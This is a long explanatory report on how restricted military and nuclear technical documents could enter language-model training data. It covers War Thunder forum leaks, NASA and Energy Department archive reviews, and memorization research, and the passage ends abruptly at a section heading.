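# Restricted technical documents in AI training data: how they get there, whether models memorize them, and what the law requires

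## What restricted technical documents are and how one could reach a language model

A restricted technical document is one whose distribution is limited by a law or an official marking, such as a weapon's maintenance manual or an engineering drawing. Some of these documents turn up on public websites. Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on enormous amounts of text, much of it from public websites. A model may therefore have learned from a document that most people have no permission to read.

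Suppose a player of an online combat game, arguing about how a jet should handle, posts a page of the aircraft's flight manual on a public forum, and moderators delete it a day later. If a crawler (a program that copies web pages automatically) visited the thread before the deletion, the page may already be part of a crawled corpus, the web text on which developers train models, and deleting the post does not remove that copy. Several technical steps determine whether a model could later reproduce the page. The legal treatment of the copy depends on which restriction the page carried, and it differs greatly from one restriction to another.

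### Four kinds of restriction

Classified information is information that a government has formally ruled secret. President Obama set out the US rules in *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the classification system, confirmed in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the order still applies. An official may classify something only if the government owns, produced or controls it, it concerns one of a list of subjects that includes weapons systems, and the official can describe the damage that disclosure would do to national security. The expected damage sets the level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The restriction applies to the information itself, so anyone who summarizes a classified report must carry its markings over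 to the summary. According to PC Gamer's *They just won't stop*, a 2021 post on the forum of the combat game War Thunder contained classified details of the British Challenger 2 tank.

Restricted Data is a category of nuclear information established by statute, the Atomic Energy Act. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material, and on the use of that material to produce energy, except for data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, the category is unique in two ways. The information is "born classified", meaning that it is classified from the moment it originates without anyone having to decide so, and the government does not have to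 own it. A private physicist who worked out a weapon design at home would, as the statute is written, have produced Restricted Data. The regulations soften this a little by requiring the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to determine in writing whether privately generated information belongs in the category. Documents that contain Restricted Data also have no automatic declassification date, whereas ordinary classified information gets one and, under the executive order, cannot be classified indefinitely.

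Export control limits who may receive information, foreign nationals above all, without making the information a state secret. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers, cover military items. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover items with both civilian and military uses, along with some less sensitive military ones. Information controlled under the ITAR is called technical data. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical data*, this includes information required to design, make, operate, repair or maintain a military item, but not general engineering principles taught in colleges, basic marketing descriptions or information in the public domain. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export", according to staff guidance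 from Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory. Task & Purpose, a military news site, reported that two pages from a manual for the Bradley, an American armored fighting vehicle, were export-controlled and open only to the Defense Department and its contractors, but not classified.

The mildest restriction is a distribution statement on an unclassified document. The Department of Defense's *Distribution Statements on DoD Technical Information* (2023) lists six, lettered A to F. Statement A allows distribution to anyone, B to US government agencies, C to those agencies and their contractors, D to the Defense Department and its contractors, and E to the department alone. Under F, the office that controls the document decides on any further distribution. These statements also appear on classified documents, but they do not make a document classified.

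UK Defence Journal reported a typical case, in which a War Thunder player posted part of a Harrier jet flight manual marked with Distribution Statement C. The journal adds that Statement C has legal weight under export laws such as the ITAR. That description is less precise than the department's own instruction, which lists export control as one of fourteen possible reasons for a statement and requires export-controlled documents to name that reason and carry a separate warning. Statement C alone therefore does not show whether export law covers the Harrier page, although a flight manual for a combat aircraft seems to fit the ITAR definition easily.

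The distribution statement goes on the cover or first page. PC Gamer's *War Thunder players have done it again* recounts that the moderator who removed the Harrier post pointed to the front cover. A person who posts one page from the middle of a manual may therefore post no distribution statement with it. Newer unclassified documents of this kind must have a short banner on every page, but the department does not require staff to re-mark older ones while they remain under its control. Searching a corpus for official markings will therefore miss some restricted pages.

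The categories can overlap. Stony Brook University's *Export-Controlled Information* notes, for example, that export control and the government's rules for handling controlled unclassified information are distinct, and that a document may fall under one or both. News coverage and forum posts tend to call all of them "classified leaks". Most manuals given this label are export-controlled or carry a distribution statement, as the Bradley and Harrier pages did. The Challenger 2 post is the exception. According to UK Defence Journal, people often say "classified" when they mean that nobody has cleared the document for public release.

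### What a leak does to the restriction

Classified information remains legally classified after a leak. The Department of Defense's *Notice to DoD Employees and Contractors on Protecting Classified Information* (2013), a memorandum dated June 7, 2013, states that classified information on a public website "remains classified and must be treated as such" until an appropriate US authority declassifies it. *DoD Warns Employees of Classified Info in Public Domain* (Aftergood, 2013) reported that the memorandum came out as news organizations were publishing a new wave of classified documents. The attached instructions forbid staff to open or download suspected classified documents on unclassified government systems. Staff who come across one by accident must report it to their security manager. Those who seek out such material, spread it, or acknowledge its accuracy or existence face sanctions.

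The memorandum applies to the department's employees and contractors, not to forum moderators or companies that run crawlers, but the principle behind it is broader. Under Executive Order 13526, an unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify information, and the Department of Defense (2023) repeated this to its staff after reports of another leak. The Code of Federal Regulations' *No comment policy* (2013) set a similar rule for nuclear information, but it required a senior official to consider declassification if a disclosure was authoritative or credible enough. It also barred people with authorized access from confirming whether publicly available nuclear information was accurate or classified. Such rules limit the evidence about training data, because an official who recognized a genuine classified page in a corpus could not say so publicly.

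A distribution statement also remains in force after a leak until the controlling office changes or removes it. Making export-controlled information public can affect whether it is still restricted, because both the ITAR and the EAR exempt published information. The litigation over gun files posted online tested what counts as published.

### How a model could hold a document and give it back

A language model consists mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge corpus. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. For example, a trained model may rate "cat" as more likely than "moon" to follow "The dog barked at the" (Lemley and Cooper, 2026, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative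 AI Models*). To produce text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text so far, and repeats.

Unlike with files on a hard disk, nobody can usually point to the numbers in a model's weights that hold a particular text. Lemley and Cooper stress that this includes the people who build the models. Most openings have many plausible continuations, but for some passages from the corpus, training has made one continuation far more probable than all the others. Lemley and Cooper compare this to a loaded die that comes up three 95 percent of the time. Such a passage is memorized, meaning that the weights encode it in a way that someone could recover. According to Cooper and James Grimmelmann in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), every large generative model memorizes some, but not all, of its training data.

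Extraction means getting a model to output memorized text word for word, or nearly so. Researchers mostly study memorization this way because they cannot read the text directly from the model's weights. If a model outputs a long, distinctive passage from its training data, the passage must be encoded in the weights. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues note in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) that this is uncontroversial among machine-learning researchers. A failed extraction is weaker evidence that the passage was not memorized, because a better attempt might have succeeded.

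Whether a user can see a memorized passage may also depend on how they access the model. A commercial chatbot runs the model within a larger system, which may include filters that block the passage before the user sees it. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, so its users decide whether to filter its output.

A model can also synthesize controlled information that it never memorized. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of an image generator that was asked for Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. It drew a recognizable Darth Vader, although no such picture existed for it to copy. In the same way, a text model might combine what it learned from textbooks, patents and news reports into a fact that the law controls, even if its training data contained no restricted documents.

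A long verbatim match suggests that a model memorized a document, but a correct fact in new wording doesn't show whether the model memorized it or got the fact another way. For some secrecy rules, the distinction hardly matters. Restricted Data is classified from the moment it is created, whatever its source. Officials can also classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something new that meets the usual standard for classification, although the executive order limits this to information that the government owns, produced or controls.

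### The chain of conditions

For a leaked document to come back out of a model by extraction, several things have to happen in turn. One can write them as a product:

*extractable documents = documents posted × share crawled × share kept after cleaning × share memorized × share that can be extracted*

Each share counts only the documents that got through the previous step, so "share memorized" means the share of documents surviving cleaning that the model memorized. If any factor is zero, so is the result. No public study has followed a restricted document from a leak through a crawl to a model's output, and each available case gives evidence on one or two of the factors.

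The War Thunder leaks and two official searches of public archives give some evidence of how many documents have been posted. A count from a single forum will miss postings elsewhere. The founder of the company behind War Thunder told Task & Purpose, for example, that the Bradley pages had appeared on other sites first. Whether a crawler copies a document depends on how long it stays up and what form it is in. PC Gamer described the leak of a manual for the F-117, an American stealth aircraft, as images, and a crawler that collects only text would miss the words in them.

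Scans of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, provide evidence about the share of documents crawled and the share kept after cleaning, when developers discard duplicates and junk. Developers can also remove chosen documents at that stage, called filtering, and the Deep Ignorance experiment tested how well filtering works.

*Hubble* (2025) addresses the share memorized by measuring how often a text must appear in a corpus before a model memorizes it. Its models have 1 billion and 8 billion weights, and all their training data is public, so researchers know everything the models were trained on. The largest corpus had 500 billion tokens, against 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3, so the results may not carry over to commercial systems. Work on unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it no longer holds or reproduces chosen material, bears on both the share memorized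 and the share that can be extracted. The main evidence on extraction comes from experiments in which open-weight and commercial models reproduced whole passages of books.

Multiplying one number from each of these cases would not give an exact overall risk, because the cases involve different documents, corpora and models. Widely read books, for instance, probably appear in a corpus far more often than a page that was online for a day, so a memorization rate for books would be a poor guide to leaked manuals. The factors also tend to rise together. When people copy a manual to many sites, crawlers have more chances to find it, and a model trained on many copies is more likely to memorize it. The average risk across all leaked documents could therefore be very low while a few widely copied ones are at considerable risk. Even if the product were zero, a model could still arrive at controlled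 information through synthesis, which requires none of these steps.

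## Military manuals posted on the War Thunder game forum

War Thunder is a free-to-play game with detailed models of real tanks, aircraft and ships. Its publisher, Gaijin Entertainment, promotes the game's realism, and players argue on the official forum about whether vehicles turn, aim or fire as the real ones do. Since 2021, some players have posted pages from military manuals to try to win these arguments. Journalists have covered the posts closely, so the forum is a useful case for studying the first factor in the chain, the number of documents posted. Their reports also give some idea of how long each post stayed up and what form it took.

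### What players posted

The first widely reported case came in July 2021. A player who identified himself as a Challenger 2 commander posted excerpts from the British tank's Army Equipment Support Publication, roughly a user manual, because he thought the developers "didn't model it correctly", UK Defence Journal reported. According to Sandboxx's *How serious are ‘War Thunder’s’ classified document leaks?*, someone had crossed out "UK RESTRICTED" on the pages and stamped them "unclassified". Overt Defense's *UK MoD Reviewing Apparent Uploading Of Classified Challenger 2 Documents* (2021) reports that Defence Equipment & Support, the UK defence ministry's procurement body, then told a senior moderator that it did not recognize the stamp and had never released the pages or considered declassifying them.

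Posting such pages doesn't help the player's case. Overt Defense understood that Gaijin had once improved the Challenger 2's turret in the game, then reversed the change when it learned that the document it had relied on was restricted.

In October 2021 a player who said he served on the French Leclerc tank made a claim about how fast its turret turns. When others doubted him, he posted pages from the gunnery manual. Other players reported the post while still arguing over whether the pages were classified, according to PC Gamer's *War Thunder fan leaks classified military documents to win an argument*. In June 2022 another user posted a photograph of a Chinese tank round on top of a technical document. Overt Defense's *Top Secret Military Documents Leaked on War Thunder Forums (Again)* (2022) noted that the round's capability was already known. Gaijin banned the user, according to TechRadar's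 *War Thunder fans can't stop leaking classified military documents*.

The next documents posted covered American aircraft. Thubron reported in *Classified military documents were posted to the War Thunder forum twice* that a player shared documents on the F-16 fighter in January 2023, and that within days somebody posted more than a dozen system manuals for the F-15E, which was not yet in the game. The technical manual for the AH-64D Apache helicopter followed in September 2023, and a page from the AV-8B Harrier flight manual in June 2025. The person who posted the Harrier page seems to have believed that the manuals could now be shared.

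The latest known incident, in June 2026, reportedly involved a document about the American M1 Abrams tank, but there is little public evidence about it. MacLeod (2026), in *Military Secrets Finally Safe As War Thunder Forums Close*, cites a social media account that counts the days since the last leak and had reached 170 on December 7. MacLeod also repeats a second-hand claim that one of the forum's own moderators posted the document.

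The table covers the seven posts with the fullest coverage.

| Document | Marking or status | Why the user posted it | Removal | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger 2 manual, edited images (UK, July 2021) | "UK RESTRICTED", crossed out; still classified | To correct the tank's model | Soon | Sandboxx, TechRadar |
| Leclerc gunnery manual, excerpts (France, October 2021) | A moderator called it classified | Argument over turret speed | After several hours | PC Gamer, Sandboxx |
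| Tank round document, photograph (China, June 2022) | Gaijin treated it as classified | Argument over armor penetration | Quickly | Overt Defense, Sandboxx |
| F-16 documents, links (US, January 2023) | Declassified; export-restricted | To support a point about the jet's missiles | Apparently within a day | Thubron, Sandboxx |
| F-15E manuals, over a dozen (US, January 2023) | Declassified; distribution limited | Unclear | Quickly | Thubron, Sandboxx |
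| AH-64D technical manual, link (US, September 2023) | Unclassified; Defense Department and contractors only | To prove a point in a debate | Quickly | Sandboxx |
| AV-8B flight manual, one page (US, June 2025) | Unclassified; Distribution Statement C | To correct the jet's handling | Immediately | PC Gamer |

### Most of the American manuals were not classified

A government body backed the label "classified" for only one of these seven documents, the Challenger 2 pages. For the Leclerc manual and the Chinese document, the label comes from the forum's staff and the press. Overt Defense put "Top Secret" in its headline about the Chinese document, whereas Sandboxx described it only as an apparently unreleased diagram and said most of its visible contents had already appeared in sales brochures and similar material. Cyber Daily's *War Thunder does it again, this time with classified documents*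 also described a post about three Russian tanks as classified.

The four American aircraft documents were all unclassified by the time players posted them, though each still carried limits on who could receive it. The Apache manual's marking matches the wording of Distribution Statement D. Headlines often wrongly described such documents as classified. Thubron's headline used the term for both January 2023 posts, but Thubron explained in the article that the F-16 document's classification had expired and only its distribution was still limited. CGMagazine's *War Thunder Players Leak Classified Military Documents… Again* is about two posts from December 2023. One concerned a Chinese export tank, and according to the article, those documents weren't considered classified. The other was the Bradley post, whose pages were export-controlled.

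In August 2023, a player posted all 730 pages of a manual for a prototype of the Eurofighter Typhoon, a European jet, hoping to get the aircraft added to the game. Seven pages were marked "NATO Unclassified" and the rest "NATO Restricted". Sandboxx concluded that nothing in the manual was classified, but this is doubtful because NATO Restricted is itself a classification level, the lowest of the alliance's four.

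### How many incidents there have been

The highest published count is about 30. In September 2023, Sandboxx gave a range of 11 to 30 "depending on how you count them", and credited much of its research to a list that a user had compiled on Steam, an online game store with community pages. The article describes 11 entries and does not explain how to reach 30. Counting documents instead of posts may explain part of the gap, since the F-15E post alone contained more than a dozen manuals and would roughly double the total.

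Other counts are lower and differ from one another. Schogol (2023), in *For 13th time, sensitive military information leaked on ‘War Thunder’*, counted the Apache manual as the thirteenth case. Earlier that month, according to PC Gamer, the publisher had guessed that the F-117 manual was "probably" the twelfth, while a volunteer-edited list had ten cases. In June 2025 UK Defence Journal called the Harrier post at least the ninth case, a lower count than others had given two years before. Gault (2026), in *‘War Thunder’ Forum, Famous for Leaking Government Secrets, Is Shutting Down*, put the total at almost 20 in five years.

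The forum seems to have had between one and a few dozen leaks, depending on what is counted. These counts leave out any post that moderators deleted before a journalist or anyone keeping a list heard of it.

### Manuals that were already online

Gaijin's guidelines, last updated in June 2025, bar export-restricted military data from its websites whether or not the data is classified. Age alone does not make a document acceptable, because only a competent authority can declassify it. Players may cite manufacturers' brochures, official government websites, legally sold books and documents in national public libraries. They may not paint over a marking or add a declassification mark without authority, as someone appears to have done to the Challenger 2 pages.

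A copy on another website does not satisfy the rule by itself. The Apache manual was already publicly available when a player shared it, but the forum's administrator replied that "Export restriction still applies", CGMagazine reported. Gaijin's founder, Anton Yudintsev, told Schogol that many restricted manuals are sold on websites that look legitimate. He said some players buy one there and bring it to the forum, and some do not understand that a declassified document can still be restricted. The rule is company policy, and it is cautious, since export law exempts published information.

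Sandboxx reported finding earlier copies of most of the leaked documents, many on sites that had hosted them for years and kept them up after the forum's moderators acted. This supports its view that the leaks gave foreign governments little they lacked. The evidence is weaker for the Challenger 2 and Leclerc tanks, because Sandboxx mentions no earlier online copy of either manual and argues instead that many crew members already had it.

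For training data, an old copy elsewhere online probably matters more than the forum post, because crawlers have had years to find it and extra copies make memorization more likely. The unclassified American manuals, which drew milder restrictions, are therefore more likely to be in a corpus than the Challenger 2 pages, though this is an inference from how widely the documents circulated. Press attention could change this ranking, because people save and repost posts that make the news. TechSpot noted that much of the classified material Gaijin had deleted was still reproduced elsewhere on the internet.

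### How deletion speed and file format affect a crawl

Moderators have become faster since 2021, when they took several hours to remove the Leclerc pages. Yudintsev told Schogol that by September 2023 Gaijin had hired more people and simplified its decisions, and was detecting such posts within minutes.

As a rough calculation, suppose a crawler visits a forum thread once a month, at a random moment. A post that stays up for six hours has about a 1 in 120 chance of being crawled. For a post that lasts ten minutes, the chance is about 1 in 4,300, and even with thirty such posts, the chance that any would be crawled is less than 1 percent. A post that stays up for the whole month is certain to be crawled. Real crawlers do not follow this schedule and may visit a busy forum far more often or skip it entirely, so only the comparison between the cases is informative.

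Quick deletion also doesn't stop people from sharing copies. Moderators removed the Bradley pages after several minutes, but some users had already copied them, and one sent them to a reporter, according to Task & Purpose's *Sensitive documents showed up on War Thunder forums. Again*. By then the pages had been spreading on other platforms for at least four days.

Whether a crawler copies a document also depends on whether the post contains the file or only links to it. PC Gamer's *More restricted military intel ends up on the War Thunder forums* reported that the F-16 player linked to files on a third-party server, or community, on the chat service Discord rather than uploading them to the forum. The Apache post was also a link. A crawler that saved only the forum page would have copied the discussion and the links but not the documents.

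When a page is posted as an image, as pages of the F-117 manual were, its words enter a text corpus only if someone retypes them or runs text-recognition software on the image. A developer who trains a model on both images and text could use the image directly. A PDF made from a word processor stores the characters themselves, so a program can copy them out. A PDF made by scanning paper may contain only images, which is a real possibility for older manuals. Even a text PDF reaches the corpus only if its builders keep PDFs, and analyses of Common Crawl give some evidence on whether they do.

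Players type their arguments about a document as ordinary text. The Leclerc player made his claim about the turret before he posted any of the manual, so a crawler could have collected the claim even if it missed the manual's pages.

### The Discord leak of 2022 and 2023

A closed chat group keeps out ordinary web crawlers more reliably than quick deletion does. A person needs an account and an invitation to read a private Discord server, and a crawler that only follows public links has neither. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, was responsible for the best-known leak from such a group. He photographed printouts of classified US intelligence documents, many about the war in Ukraine, and shared the pictures with a small Discord server. The earliest posts date from October 2022. The documents became a public scandal in April 2023, after copies began circulating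 on the messaging service Telegram and the public message board 4chan. A court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

These were mostly intelligence briefings, not technical manuals, and Teixeira did not leak them to correct a game. Crawlers could reach the forum posts as soon as they were posted, but the leaked documents were online for months before an ordinary crawler could reach them. Even after people reposted them publicly, they were photographs, which a text-only corpus would miss. Journalists then described the contents in articles that any crawler could read. A text-only model that knows something from the leak therefore probably learned it from news coverage, and it would be unlikely to reproduce a briefing word for word unless someone had transcribed it.

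War Thunder's players are now moving to Discord too. War Thunder (2026) announced on December 7 that the forum will become read-only on December 28 and that Gaijin will delete it, with all its posts and messages, after February 8, 2027. Gault reported that the leaks are not the reason. Anyone may join the new server, but its discussions will be harder for a general crawler to collect than public forum threads. Players can still copy a document from the server to an open website.

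No published work shows whether a crawler copied any of these posts or whether a model learned from one. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the posted pages with a corpus, but most researchers would breach the restriction just by having the pages. Once the forum is gone, researchers will also lose the original threads, which record what players posted and when.

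## Two official searches for restricted pages in public archives

Counts of forum leaks include only the posts that somebody noticed. Two US agencies instead searched large public collections for material that did not belong there. NASA checked its online technical reports in 2013, and the Department of Energy began searching declassified files at the National Archives in 1999. The Energy Department counted restricted pages and NASA counted missing approvals, so although both sets of figures look like error rates, they measure different things.

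### NASA's technical reports server

In March 2013, NASA took the whole NASA Technical Reports Server offline without giving a reason. The website held about 1.1 million records of aerospace research. According to Secrecy News' *NASA Technical Reports Database Goes Dark* (2013), the shutdown appeared to be a response to concerns about export-controlled information. Frank Wolf, a member of Congress, had just made a statement about alleged security violations at NASA's Langley Research Center. He wanted the agency to take down all its public technical data until staff had checked every unreviewed document for export-controlled information and removed the controlled ones. Dwayne Day, a space policy analyst, predicted that if NASA had to review everything, the site would "never go back online".

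Most of the archive went back online in stages. In emails that NASA later released under the Freedom of Information Act, a NASA official and a contractor's program manager worked out a three-phase plan (Heimerl and Dixon, 2013). The first phase covered about 820,000 records that had no full text attached or were of a kind that needed no release form, such as journal articles and issued patents. In the second, the contractor would check 37,408 full-text documents that had a release form. In the third, export control staff would review about 248,000 full-text documents that had no form or had one from before 1997. The plan set no end date for the third phase.

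The second phase cost only about a dollar per document because nobody had to read the documents. The contractor's staff checked one block of the form for a tick approving public release and for the name or signature of an export control administrator. Of the 36,591 documents they checked, 31,511 (86 percent) had the approval. The remaining 5,000 or so joined the 248,000 awaiting review.

A document failed the check if its paperwork was incomplete, whatever it contained, so the figures do not show that 14 percent of the reports were export-controlled. Officials did not accept most of the older release forms, so a harmless report from 1962 would have gone into the backlog even if someone had properly approved it at the time. On the day the check began, officials were still deciding which versions of the form to accept, and a different decision would have changed the count. Some of the 5,000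 may be documents whose reviewers had deliberately withheld approval. Those would be the most likely to contain controlled information, but the emails do not separate them from documents that a reviewer forgot to sign.

The second and third phases together included about 285,000 full-text documents, and the contractor could confirm an export control approval for only 11 percent of them. For the rest, NASA could not quickly show that anyone had done the required review before the document went online. The emails end before export control staff had worked through this backlog, so they contain no count of the documents NASA finally withheld as controlled.

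By early May the site was running again, but hundreds of thousands of documents were still missing. Aftergood (2013) argued in *NASA Technical Report Database Partly Back Online* that NASA should have searched for export-controlled information and removed only that, instead of blocking everything. This seems more proportionate, but it assumes that NASA had a way to find such information. Heimerl told the contractor that even the release forms could only be searched for by hand.

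The shutdown also came too late to contain the documents. Much of the collection had already been copied to foreign websites, Aftergood reported, citing Keith Cowing of the website NASA Watch, and other withheld reports were for sale in print. Secrecy News advised readers who depend on government records to make their own copies, so the withdrawal may have encouraged more copying. Free Government Information's *GPO Suspends Public Access to Some NASA Records* (2013) noted that links from the Government Printing Office's catalog to NASA reports might no longer work. A crawler running after March 2013 could therefore have missed a report on NASA's site but still collected it from a mirror.

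### The search for nuclear weapons data at the National Archives

Congress ordered the Energy Department's search in October 1998, in a law known as the Kyl-Lott amendment. Under President Clinton's Executive Order 12958, agencies were declassifying historical records once they were 25 years old, and many of these records went onto open shelves at the National Archives. Allegations of Chinese nuclear espionage and the department's concerns about nuclear information in released files led Congress to act, according to *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?* (Burr, 2006).

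The U.S. Code's *Atomic Energy Defense Provisions* bar an agency from declassifying a historical record until it has checked every page for two kinds of nuclear information. These are Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it exists, and the misleadingly named Formerly Restricted Data. Garfinkel and Siebert (1999), who sent agencies the plan for carrying out the law, explained that the second kind is no longer in the Restricted Data category because it mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, but is still classified. A year after passing the law, Congress extended it to records that agencies had approved for declassification before October 1998, some of which had been public for years.

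Checking every page would have been slow, so the law made an exception for records "highly unlikely" to contain nuclear information. Under the plan, agencies sorted their records by file series (groups of documents filed together). They could declassify a series in bulk if it was highly unlikely to contain nuclear information. If a series was likely to contain it, a reviewer who had passed a five-day course had to read each page. If nobody could judge a series in advance, an ordinary reviewer read each page, and the series moved into the likely group if the reviewer found any nuclear information. The Energy Department then examined declassified files for anything the agencies had missed.

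At first the law gave the department 30 days to notify Congress of a release, according to notes in the U.S. Code. For releases discovered on or after October 30, 2000, it required quarterly reports. The current version of the law, *Protection against inadvertent release of restricted data and formerly restricted data* in the U.S. Code, requires a report only in even-numbered years. The latest report listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Selected Energy Department Documents on Secrecy and Security Policy*, last updated in December 2022, dates from May 2007.

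### Pages found per million

The department's first report, the *Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1999), has the most alarming figure, 14,890 pages out of 948,000 (about 15,700 per million). But this appears to count every page of each affected document, including unclassified ones. Later reports, which have the same title with a number in front, count the classified pages separately. For example, the 515 documents in the twenty-fifth report (2007) ran to 9,191 pages, of which 1,193 were classified.

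The table gives rates for that report and for the second (1999), third (2001), fourth (2001), nineteenth (2005), twenty-first (2006) and twenty-second (2006) reports. Each rate is the number of classified pages found per million pages examined.

| Report | Pages examined | Classified pages found | Found per million | Documents with improper markings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, December 1999 | 52 million | About 40 | 0.8 | No comparable count |
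| Third, May 2001 | 100 million | 840 | 8.4 | 225 of 288 |
| Fourth, August 2001 | 28 million | 60 | 2.1 | 9 of 20 |
| Nineteenth, November 2005 | 150,960 | 115 | 762 | 56 of 59 |
| Twenty-first, May 2006 | 2,591,400 | 9 | 3.5 | 9 of 9 |
| Twenty-second, August 2006 | 465,760 | 736 | 1,580 | 24 of 116 |
| Twenty-fifth, May 2007 | 4,031,160 | 1,193 | 296 | 307 of 515 |

The highest rate is about 2,000 times the lowest. Rates in reports from the years in between also vary, but less. The rate was about 47 per million in the seventh report (2002) and 448 per million in the twelfth (2003).

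According to Burr, by August 2006 the department had surveyed 204 million pages and found 2,766 documents with 6,640 classified pages, or about 33 per million. Of these pages, 2,314 contained Restricted Data and 4,326 contained Formerly Restricted Data. This total appears to cover the first 21 reports. The twenty-second, twenty-third (2006) and twenty-fifth reports add 1,967 pages, for a total of at least 8,607.

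### Why the rates vary so much

The evidence suggests that agencies had not become more careless. The documents in the nineteenth report had become public between 1996 and 1998, so the department was finding old mistakes. It also checked 363,000 newly declassified pages for its eighteenth report (2005) and 810,425 for the nineteenth, and found no improperly declassified documents in either batch.

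The more likely explanation is that the department changed where it looked. In its third and fourth reports, it said its immediate aim was to survey the public files, identify the series "most at risk", and hold them back until staff could analyze them in detail. If it did so, the early reports describe a quick pass over nearly everything, and many of the later ones describe a search through files that staff already suspected. The page counts fit this explanation. The second, third and fourth reports account for 180 million pages, nearly nine-tenths of Burr's total, but only 940 of the 6,640 classified pages. The remaining 24 million pages or so contained the other 5,700, or very roughly 240 per million.

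Reviewers may also have read the later files more closely. Burr obtained the department's spending for each year, which works out to about 5 cents per page examined through September 2001 and about 50 cents after that. If a reviewer's time cost $36 an hour, 5 cents would pay for five seconds, enough to glance at a page but hardly enough to recognize a sensitive figure in the middle of a paragraph. Some of the later money probably went to training and to checks on new files, so the real gap may be smaller than tenfold. If it was at least fivefold, reviewers probably missed restricted pages in the files covered by the early reports, and the true rate in those files was higher than 8.4 or 2.1 per million.

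The effects of riskier files and closer reading are hard to separate, and neither explains every quarter. The twenty-first report came late in the search and listed only nine pages, but it covered microfilm from other collections. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006) called that report's error rate "vanishingly small" and questioned whether the search was still worthwhile. The next report had the highest rate in the table. Later that year, after the twenty-third report, the Federation judged that the search had reached diminishing returns, but within six months the department reported another 1,193 pages. The classified pages were evidently clustered, so a low rate in one batch of files did not reliably predict the rate in the next.

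The rates also depend on what the government considers secret. About two-thirds of the pages in the cumulative total contained only Formerly Restricted Data, a category that includes where the United States kept nuclear weapons decades ago. Burr accepts that weapon design information should stay secret but argues that much of the rest has little or no sensitivity. As an example of poor judgment, he describes a separate review in which the Defense Department blacked out Cold War missile numbers it had published in 1971, then restored them after an appeal. The Energy Department's detailed findings are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 6,640 pages were equally harmless.

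### Faulty markings

In the twenty-fifth report, 307 of the 515 documents (60 percent) had improper markings. Across the six reports in the table that include a count, 630 of 1,007 did (63 percent). The share varied widely by source. In the twenty-fifth report, all 36 documents from one State Department series had improper markings, compared with 20 of 137 from one Army series. The department thought the faulty markings might have contributed to the releases, which is plausible because a reviewer working quickly through a box relies on the stamps.

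The department's count of improperly marked documents includes those with the wrong level of secrecy, the wrong category, faulty instructions for lowering the level later, or a badly marked cover sheet, so a document in the count may still carry a secrecy marking. For example, the count would include a document stamped "Secret" but not "Restricted Data", and a computer search for the word "secret" would still find it. Bad markings would therefore cause such a search to miss at most 60 percent of these documents, and probably fewer.

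Trained reviewers with the paper in front of them also released documents that were correctly marked. The other 208 documents in the twenty-fifth report had no marking errors and still reached the open shelves. The first report describes agencies declassifying whole file series that contained properly marked nuclear records, and in the second, the department criticized a reviewing agency for failing to recognize a marked document.

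Anyone screening a crawled corpus by its markings would have both problems, along with some that archivists do not have. Declassified documents often still carry their old stamps with a line drawn through them. Text-recognition software may copy the word but lose the line, making a declassified document look secret. It may also garble a faint stamp so that a search misses it. Someone can also falsify a marking, as with the Challenger 2 pages. The Energy Department responded with a five-day course that taught reviewers to recognize nuclear information by its subject matter in records with no nuclear marking. By late 2005 it had trained 2,389 people from other agencies. The automated equivalent would be a training-data filter that classifies documents by their content instead of their stamps.

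The department spent nearly $22 million on the review, which Burr puts at about 9 cents for each page examined and $3,300 for each classified page found. At 9 cents a page, having people check a billion web pages would cost $90 million.

### Why neither rate applies to the web

There is no good reason to apply the Energy Department's rate of 33 pages per million to the web, where it would imply 33,000 pages of classified nuclear information in every billion. The department searched government records, mostly on paper or microfilm, from agencies that had dealings with the nuclear weapons program. The documents in the twenty-fifth report date from 1950 to 1966. Most web pages have nothing to do with governments or weapons, so the average rate on the web is probably far lower. A website that specializes in old military or aerospace documents could have a much higher rate.

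The archive pages became public through a reviewer's mistake, whereas a player who posts a manual page to win an argument has chosen it for its technical detail. The Energy Department's reviewers also had security clearances and classified guidance on what to look for. Researchers who study web corpora generally have neither, so even a careful scan of the web would not measure the same thing.

NASA's collection is more like training data because it was online and contained full technical reports. But the 86 percent measures how often one agency's files had completed release forms, and most documents on the web never had a release form.

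The third report includes one direct link between the archives and the internet, because the department later found three of the report's 288 documents online (about 1 percent). The department did not explain how the documents got there or how thoroughly it had looked for the others. It withdrew all 288 from public access at the Archives, but that would not have removed any copies already on other websites.

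## What scans of Common Crawl have found

The Energy Department found three of its withdrawn documents online, but a model can only learn from such a page if a crawler copies it and the copy isn't filtered out during cleaning. Most of the public evidence on these two steps concerns Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes the results for free. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had trained on a filtered version of the archive. Common Crawl supplied more than 80 percent of the tokens in the corpus for OpenAI's GPT-3. Some developers, including OpenAI for GPT-4, published nothing about their training data, so a scan of Common Crawl can't establish what their models learned from.

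### How the crawler chooses pages

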